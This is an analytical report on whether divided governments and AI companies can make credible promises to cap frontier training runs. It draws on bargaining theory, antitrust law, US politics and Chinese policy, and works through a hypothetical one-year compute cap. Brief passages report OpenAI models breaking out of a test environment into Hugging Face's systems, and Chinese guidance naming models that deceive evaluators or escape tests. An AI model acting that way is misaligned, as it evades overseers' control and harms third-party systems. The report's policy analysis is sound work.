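# Can divided governments and AI companies make credible threats and promises about restraining AI?

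## Threats, assurances and internal division: the basic ideas

A credible commitment is a pledge about future conduct that the other side believes the speaker will keep. Political scientists have studied such pledges since the early Cold War, mainly to work out how nuclear powers deter one another and why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off. Credible commitment now matters for artificial intelligence too, because some governments and companies would like to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, but few want to hold back while a rival carries on. Each therefore has to judge how far to believe what its rivals say they will do. Nearly every state and company that matters in AI is a divided actor, meaning that its parts want different things and can each help, block or undo what it promises.

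Suppose government A offers government B a deal in which A's developers keep every training run below 10²⁷ FLOP for as long as B's developers do the same. A training run is the process that produces an AI model, in which specialised chips work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The computing power this takes is called compute and is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition. The 10²⁷ figure is only an illustration. A data centre with 500,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 percent of capacity, performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second and would cross that limit after about 58 days. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a cap of this sort and notes that it would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would continue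 to improve the models trained under it.

B also needs a way to know that A's data centres are not on day 59. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreed rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) envisages a verification authority, perhaps a technical body with staff from several signatory countries, whose inspectors would do the checking.

### A threat needs an assurance

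A's offer contains a threat, that A will train larger models if B does, and an assurance, that A will hold back if B holds back. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling showed why the threat fails without the assurance. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes that he will live if he stands still, because otherwise he has no reason to stop. Schelling made the same point in the book's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he wrote that certain death may stun the victim but gives him no choice.

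The result could be worse than a failed threat in the case of AI, because if B concludes that A's developers will start their large training run whatever B does, B has a reason to start its own immediately. Schelling described the same problem in surprise attacks, where an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike first.

What A asks for also matters. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages a rival from starting something, from compellence, which pushes a rival to act or to stop. "Do not begin a run above the limit" is deterrence, and A confirms its assurance every month that both sides stay below the limit. "Shut down the run you have half finished" is compellence. B would have to give up something valuable first and trust that A won't make a second demand, and Schelling thought little besides a long record of keeping one's word could show that in advance.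 A freeze should therefore be easier to agree on than a rollback.

American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how they are counted, according to *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Pauly attributes much of this failure to missing assurances. His cases are better evidence for that than the percentages, because targets that scare easily may give way before anyone issues a threat, which leaves the stubborn ones in the count. Documents and recordings that US forces captured in Iraq in 2003 show that the Iraqi leadership came to believe over the 1990s that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose to do without the inspectors.

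Pauly calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma, because what a coercer does to strengthen a threat tends to weaken the assurance. In the case of AI, A could make its threat more believable by building a data centre that could exceed the limit within a week, but having that data centre would also make B doubt that A intends to stay under the limit.

### Why B might not believe A

If A simply announces that it will hold back, others can't tell whether it means it, because a government that planned to cheat would say the same thing. Theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because a government can make them without giving anything up. Schelling argues that nobody can make a genuine commitment with words alone, since a commitment's value lies in how hard it is to get out of.

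Recent diplomacy between the United States and China consists largely of such statements. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The dialogue and incident channel the two governments announced in September have no means of enforcement or verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding, rather than as arms control.

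Cheap talk can still convey some information. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models a threatened state that can arm or look for new allies, as well as fight or back down. Because a hostile statement may lead its target to arm or seek allies, a state has some reason not to make one idly, and its rivals can learn something when it does. This logic gives more weight to threats than to reassurances, which don't provoke such reactions.

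Even if A is sincere, it may later have reason to break its promise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fight, given that some bargain would leave both sides better off than war. One of his answers is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Another is the commitment problem, in which two sides cannot secure a bargain they both prefer to fighting because at least one of them would have an incentive to renege on it. B could therefore be certain that A's leaders are acting in good faith today and still be right to refuse the deal, if A will have strong reasons to break it next year.

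In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this distinction to AI by asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a commanding lead in AI to threaten their survival. It could convey information about what it wants, or it could change its own future choices so that aggression would no longer benefit it or would no longer be possible. Information about the present may become outdated through a power shift (a change in relative strength that makes breaking an old promise more rewarding) or a type shift (a change in what the actor wants).

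### Four costly signals

A costly signal is an action whose costs would deter an insincere sender. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) defines these by whether the sender bears the cost immediately or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. These two distinctions give four combinations, so the paper adds installment costs and reducible costs.

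A government ties its hands by ensuring that it will be penalized if it later breaks its word, but not if it keeps it. A's president might announce the training limit on television, so that voters and allies would punish a retreat. This punishment for going back on a public statement is called an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the general idea to Schelling, who wanted commitments that were impossible or too damaging to abandon.

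A cannot recover a sunk cost, whatever it does afterwards. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of large spending on facilities for testing AI models. A also pays installment costs whatever it does, but it pays them later, like the yearly expense of tracking how data centres use their AI chips. A pays a reducible cost at the start but can earn it back. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but would reduce the state's costs in a war, and so make a threat of war more credible. For a promise of restraint, A must instead recover the cost only if it shows restraint. Patell and Guest suggest escrow, in which A hands assets to a third party and recovers them only if it keeps to the limit.

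Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Signal | When the cost falls | Depends on later conduct? | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
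|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost added nothing to credibility unless the threatening country could recover it. Even a large installment cost did not produce a statistically clear gain over a free threat. Free threats still had some credibility, and in the sunk-cost experiment 54 percent of those who read one found it credible. Reducible costs seem to work best, but there are reasons for caution. Threats that cost nothing should be equally believable in all four experiments, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone had a considerable effect. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands were rated almost the same. The respondents were also judging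 threats between imaginary countries, not assurances.

Theory gives a reason to prefer tied hands and escrow for assurances, because their costs depend on what A does later. They can make a breach unattractive to A, provided that the penalty outweighs the prize. Sunk and installment costs don't change what A will want once it can profit from a breach. They can only reveal what A already wants, and Patell and Guest doubt that they do even that when the prize is overwhelming power, because an aggressive government has the most to gain from looking restrained and will accept the same costs to do so.

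### Four kinds of division

Most of this theory treats each side as a single person. Fearon concedes in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, and Slantchev, in *Military Threats*, assumes two unitary actors whose basic preferences stay fixed. This simplification is reasonable for a model of a short crisis, but it describes A poorly, because A can split in at least four ways.

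The parts of a government may disagree. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration tried to separate its nuclear demands on South Africa from the dispute over apartheid, so that South Africa could gain some relief by making nuclear concessions. Congress then passed comprehensive sanctions over apartheid, and *When Do Threats Work?* reports that South Africa's leaders did not expect a nuclear concession to bring any relief. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a milder case. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced differences with the Commerce Department over limits on AI chips, but in November 2026 he played them down and said that all officials were committed to following the president's instructions.

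A government may also disagree with its companies, which own most of the chips. CSET warns that the companies' interests may conflict with those of their home state. Even the modest American-Chinese incident channel depends on these companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Foreign observers may not distinguish between a government and its companies. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power. B may therefore blame A's government for a company's training run that the government neither ordered nor knew about.

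Companies are also divided internally. A safety team may want to delay a model that investors want on sale, and the chief executive who decides can be dismissed by the board. A company's promise of restraint does little to constrain whichever group prevails. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI companies write their own safety commitments, choose the tests and revise the terms unilaterally, and that no institution can compel them to delay or withdraw a release. California's law SB 53 requires them to report incidents, but that requirement doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

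Finally, present leaders differ from their successors. In 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to give up Libya's nuclear programme, after working hard to assure him that he would not be the next Saddam Hussein. Eight years later, both countries had new leaders, and their air forces helped to topple him.

### When a promise is safe

A promise is safe only if every party able to break it, now or later, would expect to lose more than it would gain by doing so. Let *G* be what a party would gain from a breach at a given moment and *C* what it would expect to lose. The promise is safe if *C* > *G* for each of those parties at every moment while the promise lasts.

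Suppose that A's president would gain 50 from a breach and lose 500, while the head of one of A's AI companies would gain 30 from a secret training run. The penalty for the run is 100, but inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of finding it, so the expected penalty is 20 and the company head goes ahead. The company head controls the chips and does not weigh the president's losses, so A breaks the limit even though the two people's combined expected losses of 520 far exceed their combined gains of 80. One party that fails the test is therefore enough for a breach. A may need the consent of many veto holders, the people and bodies who can block a promise, before it can bind itself, but one developer with a large data centre and about 58 days can break the limit.

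Reputation has the same weakness. Where nobody can enforce an agreement, Finke expects the main reason for states to comply to be the damage a violation would do to their reputation. But the state suffers most of that damage, and a minister about to leave office or a company about to run out of money may feel very little of it.

Doubling either the chance of detection, to 40 percent, or the penalty would raise the expected cost of cheating to 40, which is more than the gain. A could instead remove the ability to cheat. Finke mentions proposals under which the signatories would jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt a run by withholding them. A developer could not break the promise if its chips would not work without B's key, or if A's own government would reliably find and stop a forbidden run before it crossed the line.

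Each additional party that can break a promise makes it more likely to be broken, even when all of them are fairly trustworthy. If five parties each have a 95 percent chance of keeping it, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do is about 77 percent. With ten parties, it is about 60 percent. Real decisions are not independent, since company heads lobby presidents and one breach makes others more likely, so these figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, not its size.

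B has to act on what it believes is happening inside A, so it may reject a safe promise or accept an unsafe one. Governments accept promises that are far from safe. *When Do Threats Work?* treats every concession as a bet that the punishment will not come, and argues that targets take larger risks when the threatened punishment is more severe. Patell and Guest likewise think that an adversary who is unsure whether an American lead in AI would ever be decisive needs much less reassurance than one who is certain it would be.

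## Finding out who can make, block and reverse a promise

To judge government A's offer to limit its training runs, government B needs to know who inside A could block the limit, cancel it later or quietly ignore it. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared a national leader to a player at two game boards. Foreign leaders sit across one board, while legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit around the other, and a sensible move at one may be disastrous at the other. Putnam cites research finding that top decision-makers disagreed among themselves in half of the international crises studied.

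Putnam uses the word "ratification" for any domestic decision that a deal needs to take effect. A Senate vote on a treaty is one example. Another is trade unions' response to an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, because the programme fails if the unions won't cooperate. Ratification need not be democratic. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. By this definition, a company that owns the chips used to train AI helps to ratify any limit on training, even if it has no formal vote.

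### Why a weak hand at home can help a negotiator

A government's win-set is the set of deals that would win approval at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets. A small win-set therefore makes failure more likely, but it also strengthens a negotiator, who can say that people at home would reject anything less generous. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

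Suppose B wants a low cap on training runs but would accept anything up to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while A wants a high cap and its legislature would approve anything from 2 × 10²⁷ upwards. They can settle anywhere in between. If A's legislators would approve only 4 × 10²⁷ or more, B has to settle between 4 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷, which suits A better. If they insist on at least 6 × 10²⁷, no deal is possible. A's negotiator therefore has a reason to exaggerate how stubborn the legislators are, and B should give more weight to a constraint it can check, such as the number of senators opposed to a lower cap, than to a remark that unnamed generals would object.

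A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which leaders mean to keep a promise but cannot get it ratified. In voluntary defection, they could keep the promise but choose not to. In the mid-1980s, West German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver any cut in the US budget deficit that it promised, even if the president was sincere. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two kinds of defection apart, because a leader who has changed his mind has an incentive to blame the legislature.

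Division at home can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices. Each government had a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but was too weak to win alone. American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. The governments kept nearly all their pledges.

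Putnam's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that, of the people who must approve a deal, 45 percent would accept only a cap on chips, 45 percent would accept only a cap on training runs, and 10 percent would accept either. Each cap would pass with 55 percent if it were the only one on offer. If the whole 90 percent would accept only the chip cap, the training cap would fail with 10 percent. Division can help agreement in this way when people at home want different things from a deal. When they all want the same thing and differ only over how hard to push for it, as hawks and doves often do in arms talks, division makes agreement harder.

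### Four questions about a promise

B can apply these ideas by rewriting A's promise as a list of things that particular people must do or stop doing, and then asking:

1. Who must act? The answer includes the staff who schedule training runs and the officials who would stop a forbidden one, as well as whoever signs.
2. Who can block the promise before it takes effect? Legislators and courts belong here, and so does anyone whose cooperation the promise needs.
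3. Who can reverse it, and when? B should write down the dates of elections, the notice periods and the expiry dates, because a promise that is safe in March may not be safe after a November vote.
4. Who can break it without B noticing?

B should note its evidence beside each name and write "unknown" where it has none. B can then ask whether each person who could reverse or break the promise would lose more from a breach than they would gain.

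The people who can block a promise can also protect it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, calls them veto players and argues that policy becomes harder to change as their number grows and their views move apart. Many political scientists conclude that governments with more veto players make firmer commitments but adapt more slowly. According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, the literature takes this trade-off for granted.

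This conclusion needs two qualifications for AI. Veto holders protect whatever policy is already in force, and US federal policy in 2026 includes no cap on training, so the people who might later protect a cap can currently block its adoption. Once a cap exists, they can stop it from being repealed or weakened, but a developer could still secretly exceed it without their consent.

### Treaty, executive agreement, statute or company policy

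The form of an American promise determines much of the answer to the first three questions.

| Form | Who must agree to it | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone | Formal notice, often six months ahead |
| Executive agreement | The president | This president or any later one | A decision, plus any notice the agreement requires |
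| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers without him | The same bodies, or a court | A new statute or a ruling |
| Company policy | The company's management, sometimes its board | The same people | A new version of the document |

A treaty is the hardest of these promises to make, because 34 of the 100 senators can block it, but it is not the hardest to undo. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, both without asking the Senate to vote. A treaty also usually needs a domestic law to reliably bind private companies.

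Executive agreements, which presidents make without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, can change with each election. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris climate agreement, Trump took it out, Joe Biden took it back in, and Trump ordered it out again in January 2025. Executive orders, which are instructions to a president's own agencies, are just as easy to undo. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts how Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025.

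A statute is the most durable of the four, because repealing it takes a new majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. Its weakness is that a president who dislikes it can tell the responsible agency not to enforce it.

A company may be able to escape its own policy without rewriting it. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI pledges to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building human-level general AI first, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies. The company has also promised to pause development if its models reach a level of risk it calls "critical". In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several outside experts thought this might have crossed the threshold,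 but OpenAI had not confirmed it when *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported their view.

### The American dispute over slowing AI

On 28 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach became public, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories in *Open letters about AI development*.

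Few of the signatories could commit their employers to anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, but the signatories from OpenAI and Meta included their chief scientists rather than their chief executives. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of making "personal superintelligence" broadly available, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his researchers had helped shape the statement, and he wanted the government rather than any single company to decide when to slow down. The statement is good evidence that many people who build these systems would not resist a limit, but it contains no promise of one.

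On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman endorsed the call the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic, and that Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported it. Several people who could bind their companies had now publicly supported pacing, but none had named a limit.

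Trump rejected the idea the next day. He said that "we can put guardrails", but also that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States should keep its lead over China. A day later he called the companies' concerns a hoax. He did sign an accord with the company heads later in September, but it is voluntary and any signatory can leave it.

David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that they can act without permission. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one form of training and work on its next model without asking Congress. The companies reply that none of them can risk a sustained slowdown alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this view as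 a consensus among leading developers. OpenAI's pause doesn't show that a company could keep holding back while its rivals carried on.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had strong influence over its calendar. Some House Democrats asked him to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By early December, Congress had still not agreed which safeguards a law should contain.

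### How antitrust law blocks a joint promise

If the companies act together, they are subject to the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat an agreement simply to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement this way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. Amodei had suggested limits on training compute as one possible form of coordination. The firm sees much less risk in companies jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable.

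Private parties, as well as the government, can challenge these promises. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs had no leaked emails and argued instead that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The lawsuit exposes a conflict with the theory of tied hands, because a chief executive who makes a promise in public has more to lose by breaking it but also supplies the evidence for a lawsuit against it.

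The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one just to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. By October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of firms that request both regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

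The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. The department can also review a proposed collaboration in advance, though a favourable review would not bind private plaintiffs. Woodward alluded to the agencies' 2014 policy on sharing cybersecurity information, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on the pace of development.

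### State legislators and the midterm elections

Two weeks before the consumers sued, five state legislators asked the companies to do almost exactly what the consumers claim is illegal. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, called for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The legislators had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but their statement does not protect the companies from federal antitrust law. The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, so they can regulate companies but cannot promise a foreign government anything.

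The November elections changed who could block a federal law, but Trump can still veto one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill through the House. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that the need to survive a veto will favour lighter regulation.

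The Democrats also have members who can block a promise. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was strengthening the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She could do without him if she needed only a majority, but she would need Republicans like him to override a presidential veto.

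Public pressure may widen the range of agreements that could win domestic approval (the win-set). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow it down. But lawmakers have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, let alone whether to cap training.

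### What outsiders can see of China

The answers to the four questions are much shorter for China, mainly because outsiders lack the information to say more. Several official bodies responded to the American debate in September 2026. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The commerce ministry, answering American complaints that Chinese companies had copied US models, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for China to work faster on a system for managing AI security risks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

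Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, reads the foreign ministry's reply as a response to how Amodei framed the issue rather than as a position on any particular pacing mechanism. This seems a better reading than that of the many readers who thought the ministry was rejecting any slowdown, because Guo was answering a question about an essay that described a Chinese lead as a grave danger and called for continued limits on chip sales to China. No one had offered Beijing a mutual cap.

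Chinese technical guidance is closer to the American worries than the diplomacy suggests. The national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, mentions models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments in the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It also wants developers to check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to monitor a training run.

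China's binding rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. A developer that trained a very large model and kept it for internal use might therefore fall outside them. That gap would matter a great deal for a cap on training runs, because the run B most needs to know about may never lead to a public product.

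None of this shows that Chinese officials disagree with one another. A standards committee's job is to write about technical risks, and part of a foreign ministry's job is to rebut foreign critics, so a completely united government could have produced every one of these statements. The companies' incentives are also hard to read from outside. Zhipu and MiniMax are publicly traded, and Zhao points out that investor pressure can push a company to release products faster or, if money runs short, to postpone training.

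Stronger evidence of a shift would be a binding rule that gave inspectors access during training, or a known case in which a regulator made a Chinese company stop a training run. Until such evidence appears, an American analyst should write "unknown" beside most Chinese names. A Chinese analyst can follow American divisions through open letters, lawsuits and roll-call votes, so American promises may look weaker than Chinese ones only because they are easier to inspect.

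The Bonn summit suggests that each country could strengthen the other's supporters of restraint. Trump's main stated objection to slowing down is that China would win, so a Chinese limit that Americans could check would weaken his case even if nobody changed their mind about safety. On the Chinese side, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while Washington restricts China's access to advanced computing. If an American offer came with tighter chip controls, any Chinese officials who favoured a cap would have very little to support their case at home.

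### A one-year cap on training runs

Suppose Trump promises China on 1 March 2027 that, for a year, no American developer will carry out a training run above 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then jointly make the same promise.

| Question | The president's promise | The three companies' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | An agency with the legal power to stop a run, and every developer with enough chips | The three managements and the staff who schedule training |
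| Who can block it? | Courts, any developer that refuses to comply, and Congress if the agency needs a new law | Courts, private plaintiffs, the antitrust agencies and the companies' boards |
| Who can reverse it, and when? | Trump, on any day | Any of the three companies, on any day |
| Who can break it unseen? | Any developer with a large data centre, or a secret government project | Any of the three companies |

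The president's promise is weakest in the first row, because he has no chips to switch off and may lack the power to make others switch off theirs. In June 2026 his administration suspended two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but had to use export control law because no federal law dealt with AI safety. Export controls mainly govern transfers to foreigners, so a developer ordered to abandon a training run in Texas could argue in court that it had exported nothing.

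The promise would expire before the next president takes office in January 2029, so Trump is the only president B would have to worry about. He has said that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". A two-year version would add his successor to the third row. The fourth row is long in either case. The data centre in the previous section's example needs about 58 days to reach the limit, so it could complete six such runs within the year.

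The three companies control the chips and could stop tomorrow. Their difficulty is in the second row, because a joint limit on the size of training runs comes close to the kind of agreement that Holland & Knight's lawyers warn about. Each company could announce its own limit without consulting the others, but it would have no assurance that they would follow. If it made its limit depend on theirs, the consumers' lawyers could quote that as another public offer.

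The joint promise would also leave out Meta and xAI, which could train larger models without breaking it. The more progress they made, the more the three companies would gain by abandoning the cap, and if one left, the other two would have a reason to follow.

A statute that capped training for every American developer would solve several of these problems. It would cover Meta and xAI, and Trump could not revoke it alone. It would also weaken the antitrust case, because part of the consumers' argument is that no agency has compelled the companies to slow down. But it would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto, and B still could not see what a developer's chips were doing.

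## Judging a threat from a divided government

Suppose government A threatens to cut off government B's supply of AI chips if B's developers exceed a training limit. The next day, the leader of A's main opposition party calls the threat reckless, and an official in A's commerce ministry tells a newspaper that sales should continue. B has to decide how much these remarks should change its estimate of how likely A is to act.

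Quincy Wright, an American scholar of war, thought such open disagreement made democracies "ill-adapted to the successful use of threats" because critics at home can always cast doubt on a government's willingness to act, while autocrats can hide or suppress their divisions. Schultz quotes this view in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy* (2001) to dispute it. He and others argue that open politics can make a threat more believable, either because voters punish leaders who back down or because opposition parties reveal what the government would rather hide.

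### Do voters punish empty threats?

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modeled the first of these arguments. In the model, two leaders in a public crisis decide at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. Whoever backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

Suppose that A's president would lose 5 by backing down after one week, 10 after two and 15 after three, and would lose 12 by carrying out the threat. From the third week on, the president would rather act than back down. A president who would lose 40 by acting has good reason to give up early, because each week of bluffing increases the loss from backing down later. If A's president is still repeating the threat in week three, B therefore has evidence that the president is willing to carry it out. The danger is that both leaders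 may reach the point where they would rather act than back down before either learns how determined the other is.

Survey experiments support the idea that voters dislike empty threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, found that Americans disapproved of leaders who made foreign threats and then backed down, under a wide range of conditions. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated an audience-cost experiment and three other well-known studies in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. The results generally held up across these countries, but all seven are democracies, so the findings may not apply to China.

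Real crises provide much less evidence of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of them. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to trap themselves. They preferred to warn of grave consequences and leave the time, place and trigger open. A leader who later wanted to retreat could say that the rival's action fell outside the threat, that some minor gesture had already fulfilled it, or that the response would come later. Voters also cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether the leader had been consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed confrontation punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

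These findings can be reconciled. People in an experiment read about a clear threat followed by a clear retreat, and real leaders try to avoid both. Leaders who fear audience costs will also avoid the bluffs that would incur them, so historians would find few punishments even if voters were willing to punish a bluff. But audience costs do little to make a vague threat credible, because it gives voters little to hold a leader to. "We will revoke every chip licence within 30 days of a run above 10²⁷ FLOP" commits a president far more than a warning of serious consequences, so B should consider how specific A's threat is.

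Even a precise threat won't bind a president who expects to lose more by carrying it out than by backing down. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* therefore compares a president's approval after backing down with approval after winning or losing a war. If voters would punish losing a war more severely than backing down, a president who expects to lose still has a reason to back down.

### Polarisation and audience costs

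Partisan hostility could weaken audience costs, because a leader's supporters might forgive any retreat while opponents disapprove of everything the leader does. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested this in *Is There a Trump Effect?* by asking Americans, during the 2016 presidential transition, to judge a threat and a retreat by Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the damage by saying the retreat was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this excuse from Trump.

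Özdemir (2025), in *Split signals of credibility*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. The thesis covers 1,491 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) between 1816 and 2014, and treats a threat as credible if the target complied rather than responding in kind. It found that polarisation made democracies' threats less credible and those of anocracies (regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features) more credible, with no systematic effect on the threats of autocracies.

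Both results could be right. Foreign governments may wrongly expect partisans to forgive a president, and that belief is enough to make a threat fail. But Özdemir's measure is indirect, because targets also resist for reasons unrelated to voters. The American experiment is also a decade old.

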